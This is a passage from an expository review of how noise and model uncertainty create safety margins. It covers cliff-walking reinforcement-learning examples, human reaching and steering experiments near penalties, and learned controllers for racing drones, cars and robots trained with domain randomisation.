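A planner designed for random deviations that stay close together can also fail when they lead to different routes. *Direct Policy Optimization using Deterministic Sampling and Collocation* (Howell, Fu and Manchester, 2021) plans a path for a simulated car past four obstacles. The method optimises a main path, a few sample paths that represent the effect of noise, and a feedback rule that steers the car back towards the main path. For the car, the general formula gives twelve sample paths, each of which must avoid the obstacles.

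The noise-free plan passed close to the obstacles. With an assumed disturbance variance of 0.001 in each position coordinate per step, the planner found a path with a visible margin. This path converged to the noise-free one as the assumed noise fell. The margin comes from the noise and the constraint together, like the back-offs described earlier. It is modest because the samples lie one standard deviation from the average, which Howell and colleagues equate with an allowed violation probability of 32%.

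At a variance of 0.01, the sample paths went round the obstacles on different sides, and the resulting policy failed to avoid them safely. The method summarises the samples by their average and spread at each step. If half of them pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, their average may lie inside it. The added noise required a larger margin or a choice of side, but the average and spread no longer described the sample paths adequately.

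### How much noise makes a detour worthwhile

The cliff grid is simple enough that we can calculate the point at which noise changes the best path. The standard version is *Cliff Walking* in Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for reinforcement learning. It has the same layout as the icy grid described earlier, with ten cliff cells between the start and the goal. Each step again has a penalty of 1, but a fall has a penalty of 100 instead of 50. Moves are deterministic by default, though an optional setting makes the agent slip sideways.

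The shortest route takes 13 steps and passes ten cells beside the cliff. Going one row further inland takes 15. Now suppose that after each move a gust pushes the agent one cell towards the cliff with probability $p$. On the edge row, the expected penalty for falls is about $10\times100\,p$, so the two extra steps are worthwhile if

$$1000\,p>2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.2\%.$$

The true threshold is slightly lower, because the agent also has to walk again from the start after a fall.

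One row of margin is then enough, however frequent the gusts become. A gust can push the agent only as far as the edge row, and the agent can step back inland on its next move. Another gust after that move only returns it to the edge row. Moving a second row inland beforehand would make one of these corrections early, wasting two steps if no gust comes and saving none if one does.

However, the agent should step back only when enough cliff remains ahead. Returning inland adds two steps, one up now and one down at the end, while staying on the edge row adds an expected penalty of about $100\,p$ for each cell of cliff still ahead. With $p=0.5\%$, stepping back is worthwhile only if more than about four such cells remain. The best clearance therefore depends on the length of cliff remaining as well as on the strength of the wind.

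If gusts push the agent two cells, walking one row inland no longer helps. Walking two rows inland adds four steps and is worthwhile above about $p=0.4\%$. The agent then needs two moves to undo a gust, and a second gust straight after the first can push it over the edge. In a taller grid, a third row becomes worthwhile at roughly $p=4\%$. The best distance from the edge depends on how far a gust pushes the agent compared with how far it can recover before the next one.

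The risk of falling depends partly on whether a slip replaces the agent's move or follows it. In the cliff grid of *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024), a slip towards the cliff replaces the move, so an agent on the edge row can slip over the cliff while trying to step back. With a slip probability of 10%, an agent that always tries to return to its chosen row falls on about 65% of crossings along the edge row, 10% of those one row inland and 1% of those two rows inland.

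*Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) tested what happens if a planner doesn't know about the noise. It compared two ways of correcting a noise-free simulator with data from a noisy cliff grid, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. GAT learned only the most likely result of each action, while SGAT learned the probabilities of all the results. The experiment varied the chance of a random move from zero to one and averaged the returns over 10,000 attempts at each level.

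The GAT planner, which did not know about the noise, always took the shortest path, beside the cliff. The SGAT planner did better at every noise level between the two extremes. At zero there was no noise, and at one every move was random, so the choice of action made no difference. Reaching the goal earned 100, a fall carried a penalty of 10 and ended the attempt, and each step carried a penalty of only 0.1. A two-step detour was therefore worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a fall by just 0.2 percentage points.

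### Three learners on a cliff without wind

An agent can also keep away from the cliff when the transitions have no noise. The textbook section *Q-learning* compares Q-learning and SARSA on the standard grid, where each agent chooses a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which would be best if the agent stopped exploring. But one random action in four is a step down, so on the edge row the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each move and falls on about 22% of crossings. SARSA, which evaluates the policy with its random actions included, learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training.

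SARSA's margin depends on the exploration rate. By the calculation for gusts, moving one row inland is worthwhile if a quarter of that rate exceeds 0.2%, so the rate must exceed about 0.8%. If exploration fades to zero, both methods converge to the path along the edge. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) reports the same difference between the two methods in a similar grid with 30% exploration, and notes that researchers often reduce exploration to zero during training or switch it off for the final test.

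If a designer stops SARSA's training while exploration is still high, the final policy may keep a margin that also helps in real wind. The margin would be the right size only by coincidence, because the agent has learned nothing about the wind.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, describe a third method, *G-learning*, which stays away from the cliff for another reason. Early in training, an agent's estimates rest on few samples, and an action may look best only because of luck. G-learning therefore adds an information cost to discourage the agent from committing to particular actions too soon. If the agent would choose an action with probability $\rho$ before learning anything and its policy now chooses it with probability $\pi$, the information cost is

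$$\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ grows during training, so the cost gradually disappears. The method takes the same kind of log-exponential average over actions that Kappen takes over paths, with $1/\beta$ as the temperature. The designer sets this temperature by a schedule, whereas Kappen's comes from the physical noise and the cost of effort.

Far from the cliff, a random action does little harm, so the agent has less reason to depart from its initial random policy. Beside the cliff, it must rule out stepping down, which adds to the information cost. The method therefore favours paths further from the edge early in training.

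Fox and colleagues compared G-learning with Q-learning and with Expected SARSA, a variant that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes. Moves were deterministic, and the exploration rate stayed at 10%. The penalty for falling off the cliff was only 5, plus the return to the start. Over the first 250,000 steps, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA and converged faster to the correct values.

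In this experiment, $\beta$ grew by one millionth per step. After 250,000 steps, ruling out one of four equally likely actions still carried the same penalty as 1.15 ordinary steps. After four million steps on the same schedule, the penalty would equal that of only 0.07 ordinary steps, and the update rule would be close to that of Q-learning, which learns the path along the edge.

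## Experiments on people moving near a penalty

People learn to control their movements by practice, without equations or known probabilities, and their muscles never repeat a movement exactly. Wolpert and Landy (2012), in *Motor Control is Decision-Making*, treat movement as a decision problem in which a person looks for the movement with the highest expected utility, given uncertainty in the senses, the muscles and the task. Experimenters can set the penalties and use a computer to add noise of a known size, but they cannot set how much a person minds effort or losing points.

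### A virtual cliff

Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, simulated a cliff on a computer screen. Each of eight young adults held a fixed handle while a cursor crossed the screen from left to right in about 1.7 seconds. Pushing or pulling on the handle accelerated the cursor up or down as if it had a mass of 80 kilograms. Hitting the target, halfway up the right-hand edge, exactly earned 100 points, and the score fell with the square of the cursor's final distance from it. In some blocks of trials, the horizontal midline of the screen was the cliff's edge, and a force of 65 newtons pulled the cursor down whenever it was below that line. Falling did not itself lose points, but climbing back took a lot of force and could leave the cursor farther from the target at the end.

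Most trials started about 2.5 centimetres above the edge, and the target was level with the edge, so people had to approach the cliff eventually. They could choose only how long to stay away.

Everyone completed six blocks, one for each combination of cliff or no cliff with no, small or large noise. The noise randomly changed the cursor's acceleration at every time step, and its standard deviation was 60% higher in the large-noise blocks. Each block had 50 practice trials and 300 scored ones, and the analysis used the last 200 successful trials. For the cliff blocks, it included only those that started above the edge.

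Berniker and colleagues estimated a quadratic cost function for each person from the block with neither cliff nor noise. They estimated weights for the cursor's position and speed, the force on the handle and how fast that force changed. The points fixed the weight on the final miss. Without refitting, they then computed the behavior that would minimize each person's expected cost in the cliff blocks. This is a demanding test because a cost function fitted to the cliff data could have explained almost any distance.

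| Block | Mean distance from the midline, people (cm) | Mean distance, model (cm) | Comparisons in which a person differed from their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff, no noise | 1.80 | 1.65 | 19 of 32 |
| Cliff, no added noise | 2.06 | 2.19 | 25 of 32 |
| Cliff, small noise | 3.73 | 5.33 | 29 of 32 |
| Cliff, large noise | 4.99 | 6.69 | 27 of 32 |

Without any noise, a cliff would give someone who starts above it no reason to change course, so the top row can serve as the baseline for the safety margin. People's margin over this baseline was 3.2 centimetres under large noise and 1.9 under small noise, while the model's was 5.0 and 3.7. Even without added noise, people kept an extra quarter of a centimetre, presumably because their hands were unsteady. They moved in the direction the theory predicts, but under added noise their margin was only about half to two-thirds of the predicted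 one.

The shortfall does not show that people were reckless, because the model may be wrong. The last column counts significant differences on four measures for each of the eight people, and more than half of the comparisons showed one even in the block used to fit the cost functions. People's peak forces were a few newtons in that block but around 50 or 60 newtons with the cliff and noise, and a cost function fitted to gentle pushes may no longer apply at such forces. Saving effort is not an obvious explanation for the shortfall, since people's peak forces under noise were higher than the model's. Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out that people minimise a single, stable cost.

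The experimenters did not analyse the blocks with noise but no cliff, which served to familiarise people with the kicks. Analysing them would have shown whether noise alone changes people's steering. Certainty equivalence implies that it should not if costs are quadratic, but people may not follow that rule. The missing comparison matters most for the peak distance from the cliff, which rose from 2.6 to 10 centimetres, because random kicks raise the highest point of a path even if the person steers exactly as before.

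Dunning, Ghoreyshi and colleagues (2015), in *The Tuning of Human Motor Response to Risk in a Dynamic Environment*, had twelve people play a driving game. They tilted a tablet to steer a car along a winding two-lane road while random jolts pushed the car sideways 30 times a second. Touching the grass beside the road almost stopped the car. As the jolts grew, people drove closer to the middle, even though the line between the lanes also slowed them down. When water with a 500-point penalty replaced the grass on both sides, they moved more than 20 pixels further from the edges of the 500-pixel road.

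People kept the extra clearance even at the two lowest noise levels, where nobody had ever run off the grass-lined road, even in practice. They had no past accidents to correct for at those levels, so they must have anticipated a failure they had not experienced. Dunning and colleagues did not compute an optimal position, so it is unknown whether people anticipated the failure correctly. A large response to the penalty could reflect risk aversion or overestimating how often extreme jolts occurred.

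### Pointing beside a penalty circle

Pointing tasks make the optimum easier to compute, because the movement is too fast to correct and only its endpoint earns or loses points. A person has to touch a green circle on a screen within a short time limit. A red circle beside it, often overlapping it, carries a penalty. If $G(e)$ is the number of points for ending at $e$, and $p(e\mid a)$ is the probability density of ending there after aiming at $a$, the expected gain is

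$$EG(a)=\int G(e)\,p(e\mid a)\,de .$$

Aiming farther from the red circle makes a penalty less likely but makes missing the green circle more likely. The best aim point balances these two risks, and it moves farther from the red circle as the scatter grows, at least while the scatter is small compared with the circles.

In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults came close to this optimum. They aimed further from the penalty circle when the penalty rose or the circles were closer together, and a regression of their aim points on the best ones had a slope of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *Optimal Compensation for Changes in Task-Relevant Movement Variability*, Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues (2005) artificially increased the variability and found that people compensated for it. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*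 tested timing rather than position. People earned rewards for finishing a movement within a time window, and they allowed almost optimally for the uncertainty in their own timing.

Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, increased the noise in the movement itself. When a visual scene drifts sideways during a reach, the hand follows it by reflex. They made the scene drift left, drift right or stay still in random order, starting halfway through the reach, so people could neither plan for the drift nor correct for it in time. In eight of nine people, this multiplied the horizontal variance of the endpoints by 2.5 to 3.8 and left the vertical variance about the same.

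All eight then aimed further from the penalty circle. The ninth person saw the same drifting scenes, but that person's scatter did not increase and their aim points did not move. This suggests that the other eight were responding to their own larger errors and not to the moving background, though one person is weak evidence.

The eight participants did make one systematic mistake. They shifted their aim by about the same amount whether the penalty circle was beside the target or above or below it, although only their horizontal scatter had grown. A model that averages the scatter over all directions predicted their aim points well (a slope of 0.94), while a model that uses the true shape of the scatter did not (0.34). The participants seem to have tracked the size of their errors but ignored the direction. They aimed too close to a penalty at the side, where the extra scatter was dangerous,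 and farther than necessary from one above or below.

### Aiming too close

Other experiments find that people aim in the wrong place even when errors matter in only one direction. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, asked 21 people to make a quick reach towards a line 30 centimetres away. The closer they came to the line, the more points they earned, up to 100, but crossing it earned nothing. Most people aimed closer to the line than they should have to maximize their expected score. Researchers call this *risk-seeking*, a term that describes how close to the line people aim without explaining why.

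If the score rises evenly from zero at 7 centimetres to 100 at the line, each centimetre of clearance lowers the score by 4.3 points, and the trade-off is almost the same as for the walker who takes a single step near a cliff. A person whose reaches scatter with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre should aim 2.1 centimetres short of the line and will cross it on 1.7% of reaches. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the best aim is 3.5 centimetres short, and the person will cross the line on 3.9% of reaches.

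Ota and colleagues tested whether people aim badly because they don't know their own scatter. On the second day, after every 50 reaches, they showed eleven of the participants where all 50 had ended. The display did not help these participants, whose average distance from the best aim point was 3.9 millimetres, compared with 3.0 in the group that saw no display, a difference well within chance. In a further task, people saw a picture of a distribution and moved it to the position where they thought it would earn the most. They placed a bell curve less accurately than a uniform distribution, which earns the most when its far edge is on the line. Ota and colleagues conclude that people have the information they need but combine probabilities and rewards incorrectly.

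Practice may do little to help people find the best aim point. In an earlier experiment, people still had not converged on the optimum after nine days. A partial explanation is that the expected score changes little near its maximum. With a scatter of 2 centimetres, aiming 3 millimetres too close to the line lowers the expected score by only 0.2 points out of about 81, while the score of a single reach varies by about 18 points. A person would have to try each aim point thousands of times to notice the difference.

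Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, studied eye movements in 120 people. The target was a bar with a reward on one half and a penalty on the other. Both grew towards the centre, and the penalty was twice the reward. After 300 trials, the experimenters began to add random errors to the feedback about where people had looked. This moved the best aim point away from the penalty by 0.24 to 0.28 degrees of visual angle, but people moved their aim by only 0.09 degrees, about a third as far. Their smaller shift may have been reasonable, because the instructions said that a different algorithm would now compute where they had looked, so they could blame the measurement instead of their eyes.

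Six groups received different feedback, and the people who saw their score after every trial earned the most. Summaries of the last 30 trials, which show the scatter directly, worked less well. Even in the most successful group, 59% of trials under the added noise ended too close to the penalty half and only 13% too far from it. In the other groups, the share that ended too close rose from 30% to 41% when the noise began. Some of the apparent risk-seeking may therefore be a failure to adjust fully to new noise.

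Researchers still disagree about how good people are at this. *Variability of visually guided reaches depends on reach distance and duration* (Sun, Li and Landy, 2026) describes reaching under risk as near-optimal, while Ota and colleagues list studies on each side. One difference between the tasks that seems important is that a hit anywhere in a green circle earns the same reward, whereas in the tasks of Ota and Wolf the reward is highest right beside the penalty. The two views are also partly compatible, since someone who consistently aims a few millimetres too close to the penalty can still earn nearly the highest possible score.

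### A ball without a cliff

In all these tasks, noise shifts the movements of risk-neutral and risk-averse people in the same direction. Telling them apart therefore requires computing the risk-neutral optimum, and the cliff experiment shows how uncertain that calculation can be.

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, avoided the problem by using a task without a hazard. Six people steered a virtual ball that took one second to reach a target line, while random forces pushed it left or right. They lost points for the squared distance between the ball's final position and the centre of the line, and for the squared steering force summed over the trial. The dynamics were linear and the noise was additive, so certainty equivalence applies, which means a risk-neutral person should make the same correction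 for a given position and velocity of the ball, however strong the noise.

A risk-averse person should not. In the earlier example of a walker at distance $x$ from a line, the cost of a correction $u$ followed by a gust $w$ was $u^2+(x+u+w)^2$. Suppose the walker minimises the average cost plus $k$ times its variance. (Nagengast and colleagues average an exponential of the cost, which has a similar effect.) For Gaussian gusts with standard deviation $s$, the variance is $4s^2(x+u)^2+2s^4$, and the best correction is

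$$u=-\,\frac{1+4ks^2}{2+4ks^2}\,x .$$

With $k=0$ the walker corrects half the deviation in any wind. With $k=0.25$ it corrects 67% for $s=1$ and 83% for $s=2$. A gust changes the squared distance more when the walker is already off the line. Returning to the line therefore makes the cost more predictable, so a risk-averse walker will put in extra effort to get back to it.

Nagengast and colleagues tested each person with two noise levels and two penalties on steering. They estimated how strongly the steering force late in each trial depended on the ball's state 150 milliseconds earlier. Five of the six people corrected a given deviation in position more strongly under high noise when the penalty on steering was low, and four did when the penalty was high. Responses to the ball's velocity did not change significantly, but risk aversion predicted only a small change in them. Steering also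 made up a larger share of the total cost under high noise, whereas for a risk-neutral person the share would stay constant.

The researchers examined several other explanations. One was that people adapted imperfectly when the scale for converting hand movements into forces changed. The computer used a different scale at each noise level to keep the hand movements similar in size. But people who started with one scale behaved much like those who started with the other. Simulated risk-neutral controllers with delayed and imprecise vision also changed their corrections very little.

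The design also has an advantage over the cliff when people misjudge the noise. Someone who underestimates it will keep too small a margin from a cliff and look risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral person's corrections to the ball do not depend on the noise, so misjudging its strength cannot change them. The design does assume that people care about the points as given. If someone privately dislikes large misses, and that dislike grows faster than the square of the distance, their corrections would also be stronger under noise, even if they minimise expected cost.

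The ball task contains no hazard, so it cannot show how large a margin risk aversion would add near one. Its results also don't conflict with the risk-seeking aim in Ota and colleagues' experiment, because people's attitude to risk varies with the task. Nagengast and colleagues also point out that the stronger corrections could be a precaution against an inaccurate model of the ball, since robust and risk-averse controllers behave alike. Maurus, Jackson and colleagues later found a similar pattern in real reaching in *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments* (2023). When physical disturbances varied over time, people responded more strongly to what they saw and felt, and how strongly they responded depended on how variable the disturbances were. People in such an environment may also be unsure of the dynamics, so caution about the model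 is at least as plausible a cause as risk aversion.

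## Learned controllers trained on uncertain dynamics

A robot's designers know its objective exactly because they wrote it, and they can choose how much randomness to include in training. The cause of a safety margin should therefore be easier to identify in trained robots than in people. But designers who want a robot to work often change the reward, the simulator and the noise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced the margin.

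Much of the evidence comes from drone racing, in which a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) has to fly through a series of square gates in order as fast as it can. The fastest path passes close to the gate frames, which are the hazard.

### Reinforcement learning against optimal control

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compares three drone controllers. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, then steers the drone towards the position it should have reached at each moment. Contouring control follows a path without fixed timing and weighs progress along the path against deviation from it. The third controller is a small neural network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. All three rely on the same simplified model of the drone, called the nominal model. The table gives the average lap time and the share of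 successful runs.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulation with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps on the nominal model, but it failed in more than half of its 50 test flights, which began at different positions and had a 40-millisecond delay and random variation in thrust and drag. A time-optimal plan uses full power throughout, leaving none for corrections. Earlier researchers had planned with less thrust than a physical drone's motors could deliver. Trajectory tracking then succeeded every time, but its laps took 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was 0.77 seconds faster but failed in 15% of its physical runs.

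To find out why the learned policy did better, Song and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to track the time-optimal path, with the same quadratic cost as the optimal controller. The resulting policy followed the path less accurately than the optimal controller did, and it also failed under realistic aerodynamics. The learning algorithm was therefore not the source of the advantage. They then trained a policy with the same algorithm but a different reward, which at step $k$ was

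$$r_k=\lVert g-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g-p_k\rVert-b\lVert\omega_k\rVert .$$

Here $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The drone earns a point for each metre it gets closer to the centre of the gate, minus a small penalty for rotating, and loses 10 points for a collision. This policy passed closer to the middle of the gates than the path-tracking policy and got through every gate in the realistic simulation.

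### Why the drones kept to the middle of the gates

Neither policy trained on varied drone physics, so such variation cannot explain the extra margin. Song and colleagues attribute the margin to the change of objective, but that change could have produced it in more than one way.

The tracking cost does not include the gates. It is symmetric, like the squared distance from a line beside a drop, so noise gives little reason to move the path. The progress reward comes with a collision penalty, so flying close to the frame lowers the expected reward whenever the drone's movements are partly random. Training included some randomness because the policy explored by drawing its commands from a Gaussian distribution. The extra room may therefore have the same cause as SARSA's distance from the cliff. Song and colleagues also started training flights from many different states, so the policy had to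 learn approaches to the gates that a single ideal path would not include.

The reward is also higher for crossing near the middle of the gate, even without noise. Over the approach to a gate, the progress terms add up to the drone's distance from the gate's centre at the start minus its distance when it passes through. A drone that crosses half a metre from the centre therefore loses half a point. Room that a drone keeps for this reason counts as clearance rather than safety margin.

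Later work suggests that this effect is large. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) used almost the same reward on a small figure-eight track with gates 1.5 metres wide. They computed that the fastest possible lap for one of their drones took 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 seconds if the drone had to pass through the centre of every gate. Their fastest learned policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation. Flying through the centres would account for 0.46 of the 0.53 seconds between that time and the fastest possible lap. One of their policies earned about 1.7 points per gate, so crossing half a metre off-centre would have lost it nearly a third of that gate's reward.

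Ferede and colleagues conclude that the reward does not fully match the goal of a fast lap. Their calculation shows what is lost by taking the central path, but exploration noise and the risk of missing a gate could also have contributed to the policy taking it. Separating these causes would require training runs that differ only in the amount of exploration, or only in the reward's target point.

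Some designers add the margin themselves. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-camera drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions. The real gates had 1.5-metre openings, but the team trained its networks on smaller ones, which amounts to a back-off. The network M16 had a best time of about 16 seconds for two laps. M23's best was about 23 seconds, but it was the most reliable network, succeeding in 88.4% of 43 flights. M22 and M23 had trained on the smallest gates. The networks also differed in their rewards and in the variation used in training, so the comparison cannot show how much reliability came from the smaller gates alone.

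Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated crash rates predicted real ones poorly, because the simulator did not accurately model errors in locating the drone from camera images. Training with a smaller gate can still leave room for such errors. By contrast, Song and colleagues' drone got nearly exact positions from a motion-capture system. It flew closer to the gate frames than three human champions did, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to the accurate position data. The theory predicts a smaller margin when there is less uncertainty, but the pilots also reacted more slowly than the drone and may have minded a crash more.

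### Training on many versions of the robot

Designers rarely know a robot's mass, friction and motor strength exactly. In *domain randomisation*, they draw new values of these parameters at the start of each training episode, usually from a range around their best estimates. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters and $J_\pi(\xi)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ on a robot with those parameters, training looks for the policy that minimises

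$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_\pi(\xi)\big].$$

Training on uncertain dynamics turns model uncertainty into variation that the learner experiences. The real robot has one set of parameters, but a policy that cannot identify that set has to choose actions that do well on average over all the possible sets.

Suppose a walker at distance $x$ from a line makes a correction $u$ of unknown strength $b$ and ends at $x+bu$. If $b$ averages 1 with variance $c^2$, and the penalties are squared as in the earlier examples, the best correction is $u=-x/(2+c^2)$, the same as for noise that grows with the command. For a single step, it makes no difference whether the strength varies at random or is fixed and unknown. Over many steps it does, because a walker who remembers earlier corrections can work out a fixed $b$ and adjust, while a walker without memory keeps making a compromise that works on average.

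With a smooth cost function, the compromise loses little performance. Variation of 30% either way lowers the correction only from 50% to 49.3% of the deviation. Near a sharp limit, the loss is much larger. The highest speed at which a car can take a corner grows with the square root of its grip, so a car that must stay on the road when its grip may be up to 30% above or below average has to corner at 84% of the speed that average grip would allow. If the real car has average grip, it takes every corner 16% slower than it could.

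Ferede and colleagues measured the effect by comparing policies that differed only in the range of randomisation. The table gives their results for a drone with five-inch propellers. The simulated crashes occurred in simulations that used the drone's estimated parameters, and each policy also made three real flights.

| Randomisation, either way | Crashes in simulation | Gates passed in a real flight of up to 12 seconds | Mean speed in real flight (m/s) |
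|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8–13 | 7.0–7.5 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 46–47 | 8.6–8.7 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 48–49 | 8.1–8.2 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 41–42 | 7.0 |

The policy trained without randomisation was the fastest in simulation but soon failed on the real drone. More randomisation lowered the speed but reduced crashes, even in the simulation with the estimated parameters, where the extra robustness was not strictly necessary.

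The drone showed caution mainly by flying more slowly rather than by taking a longer path. Based on the simulated speeds and gate counts, it flew about 2.3 metres per gate without randomisation and 2.0 with the widest randomisation range. A slower drone can turn more tightly, so its path can be shorter. It is unclear whether the drone also passed further from the gate frames, because a short path can cut close to them.

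### How much variation is enough

Randomisation has a similar effect on cars. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) raced a model car on a 17-metre track. During training, they multiplied the car's parameters by random factors with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. As they varied the tyre friction more, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less beyond the edge of the track. When they varied all the parameters of the car's motion instead of friction alone, laps were slower but the car strayed further, so slower driving was not always safer.

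A policy trained with a friction variation of 2% averaged 5.77 seconds per lap, compared with 5.80 for an optimal controller and 5.94 for an expert human driver. The optimal controller strayed least from the track, with an off-track error less than half the learned policy's. The emphasis on speed in training also influenced this comparison, since the learned policy's penalty for leaving the track was equivalent to losing only one metre of progress.

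Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the longer laps to the policy's lack of memory. It could not infer the friction from the car's recent responses, so it had to drive in a way that worked across the whole range. Ferede and colleagues, however, found no clear improvement when they gave their drone policy its recent actions or states, or, in another version, the true parameters. Knowing the true parameters cannot make the best possible policy worse and should usually make it better, so the policy may not have learned to use them during training.

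A policy may lose much less speed when it can observe the variation. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones against varied opponents. The policy received the position and velocity of every other drone, so it could keep its distance when one was near and fly fast otherwise. In 64,000 simulated races with four drones each, it had about half as many collisions as a policy that had trained alone, and its average lap time was only slightly longer, at 4.96 seconds compared with 4.93. The reward also contained a term for proximity to other drones, so the policy's caution did not come only from the variety of opponents.

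The variety still mattered. Drones that had learned together avoided each other almost perfectly by settling on complementary routes. But when Geles and colleagues raced each of these policies against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The policies had learned to avoid particular partners, much as a policy trained on one set of parameters learns to fly one particular drone.

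Both too little and too much randomisation can reduce a controller's accuracy. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-kilogram walking humanoid to follow velocity commands. They varied the masses of its parts by up to 20, 40 or 60% either way, with similarly narrow, medium and wide ranges for most other parameters. The forward velocity error was 0.345 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.201 with the medium range and 0.265 with the wide one. The narrow range may have been too small to cover even the differences between the training and test simulators. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy with very wide ranges to conservative behaviour. Sideways and turning accuracy hardly changed, so the best range depends on which error is measured.

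Widening the ranges also does nothing about effects that the simulator leaves out, so the type of variation can matter more than its width. When Cha and colleagues added springiness to the joints in simulation, the policy trained with ordinary randomisation stopped making progress. They trained another policy while a neural network disturbed the joint torques based on the robot's state, with the network's weights redrawn at random for each episode. With the springy joints, this policy still walked at 0.36 metres per second, against a command of 0.8. On a soft gym mat, the real robot fell with every policy from ordinary randomisation and stayed up with every policy from the new method. The new policy was also more accurate in the normal simulation, with a forward error of 0.134 metres per second.

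Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, tried to keep the robustness of randomisation without its excess caution. They had seen four-legged robots walk with their bodies lower after randomised training, as a precaution against disturbances. Their method has two stages:

1. They train an ideal policy in a simulation without randomisation, together with a model that predicts what the robot will sense next.
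2. They train a second policy with randomisation. At each step it receives the ideal policy's action and the predicted result as extra inputs, and the prediction has less influence when the model is unsure of it.

On rough slopes, the average error in following the commanded velocity fell from 0.387 to 0.162. On stairs it fell from 2.371 to 0.992, although the turning error rose slightly. The robots also coped better with heavy loads and pushes.

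The method computes the extra inputs from what the robot already senses, so they add no new information about the robot. If ordinary training had found the best policy for its range of parameters, these inputs could not have improved it. Some of the lost performance must therefore have come from incomplete learning rather than from the unavoidable effects of uncertainty.

In lecture notes titled *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain. The randomisation ranges should be plausible, and parameters that depend on each other should vary together, since a heavier robot, for example, usually has more inertia.

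### Robots that slow down in unfamiliar places

A robot can estimate how uncertain it is and act accordingly, instead of preparing a fixed policy for every possibility. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built a drone and a model car that learned from camera images to avoid obstacles. The vehicles had to collide sometimes to learn what leads to a collision, and the aim was for those collisions to happen at low speed.

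The robot trains several neural networks on different random samples of its experience. Given an image and a planned sequence of actions, each network produces a score $f$, which the logistic function $L(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ converts into a probability of collision. Randomly switching off parts of the networks gives further variation in the scores. Where the robot has plenty of experience, the scores should agree, and in an unfamiliar place they should differ. The robot then uses the cautious estimate

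$$\tilde P=L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda_{\text{std}}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\Big)$$

and chooses the plan with the lowest total of

$$C_{\text{task}}+\tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,v^2 ,$$

where $v$ is speed and the task cost penalises departures from a target speed. The constant $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ sets how much disagreement raises the estimate, and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ sets the weight of a collision.

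Suppose the target speed is 1.2 metres per second, the task cost is the squared shortfall from it, and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}=10$. If all the networks output a score of $-3$, the estimated probability of collision is 5% and the best speed is 0.81 metres per second. If the average score is still $-3$ but the standard deviation is 2, then $\lambda_{\text{std}}=1$ raises the estimate to 27% and lowers the best speed to 0.33 metres per second.

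Only part of this extra caution is risk aversion. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of the networks' probabilities is about 13%, because scores above the mean raise it more than scores equally far below the mean reduce it. A risk-neutral robot should therefore also slow down when the networks disagree, though less than the formula requires.

In simulation, the drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Without the disagreement term, it approached the target speed but had fast collisions during training. With the term, its collisions were slower, although a large $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ also slowed its learning. The benefit came from slowing down where disagreement was high, rather than from general caution. When Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement with a constant, values of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and reduced its performance, while a value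 of 100 made it safer but far too slow. Raising only the collision weight did not make training safer either.

The evidence from real robots was weaker. A drone with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second had substantially fewer collisions with $\lambda_{\text{std}}=2$, but its final performance was worse than without the term. With $\lambda_{\text{std}}=1$, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as before. Kahn and colleagues ran the car experiment only twice with each setting, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

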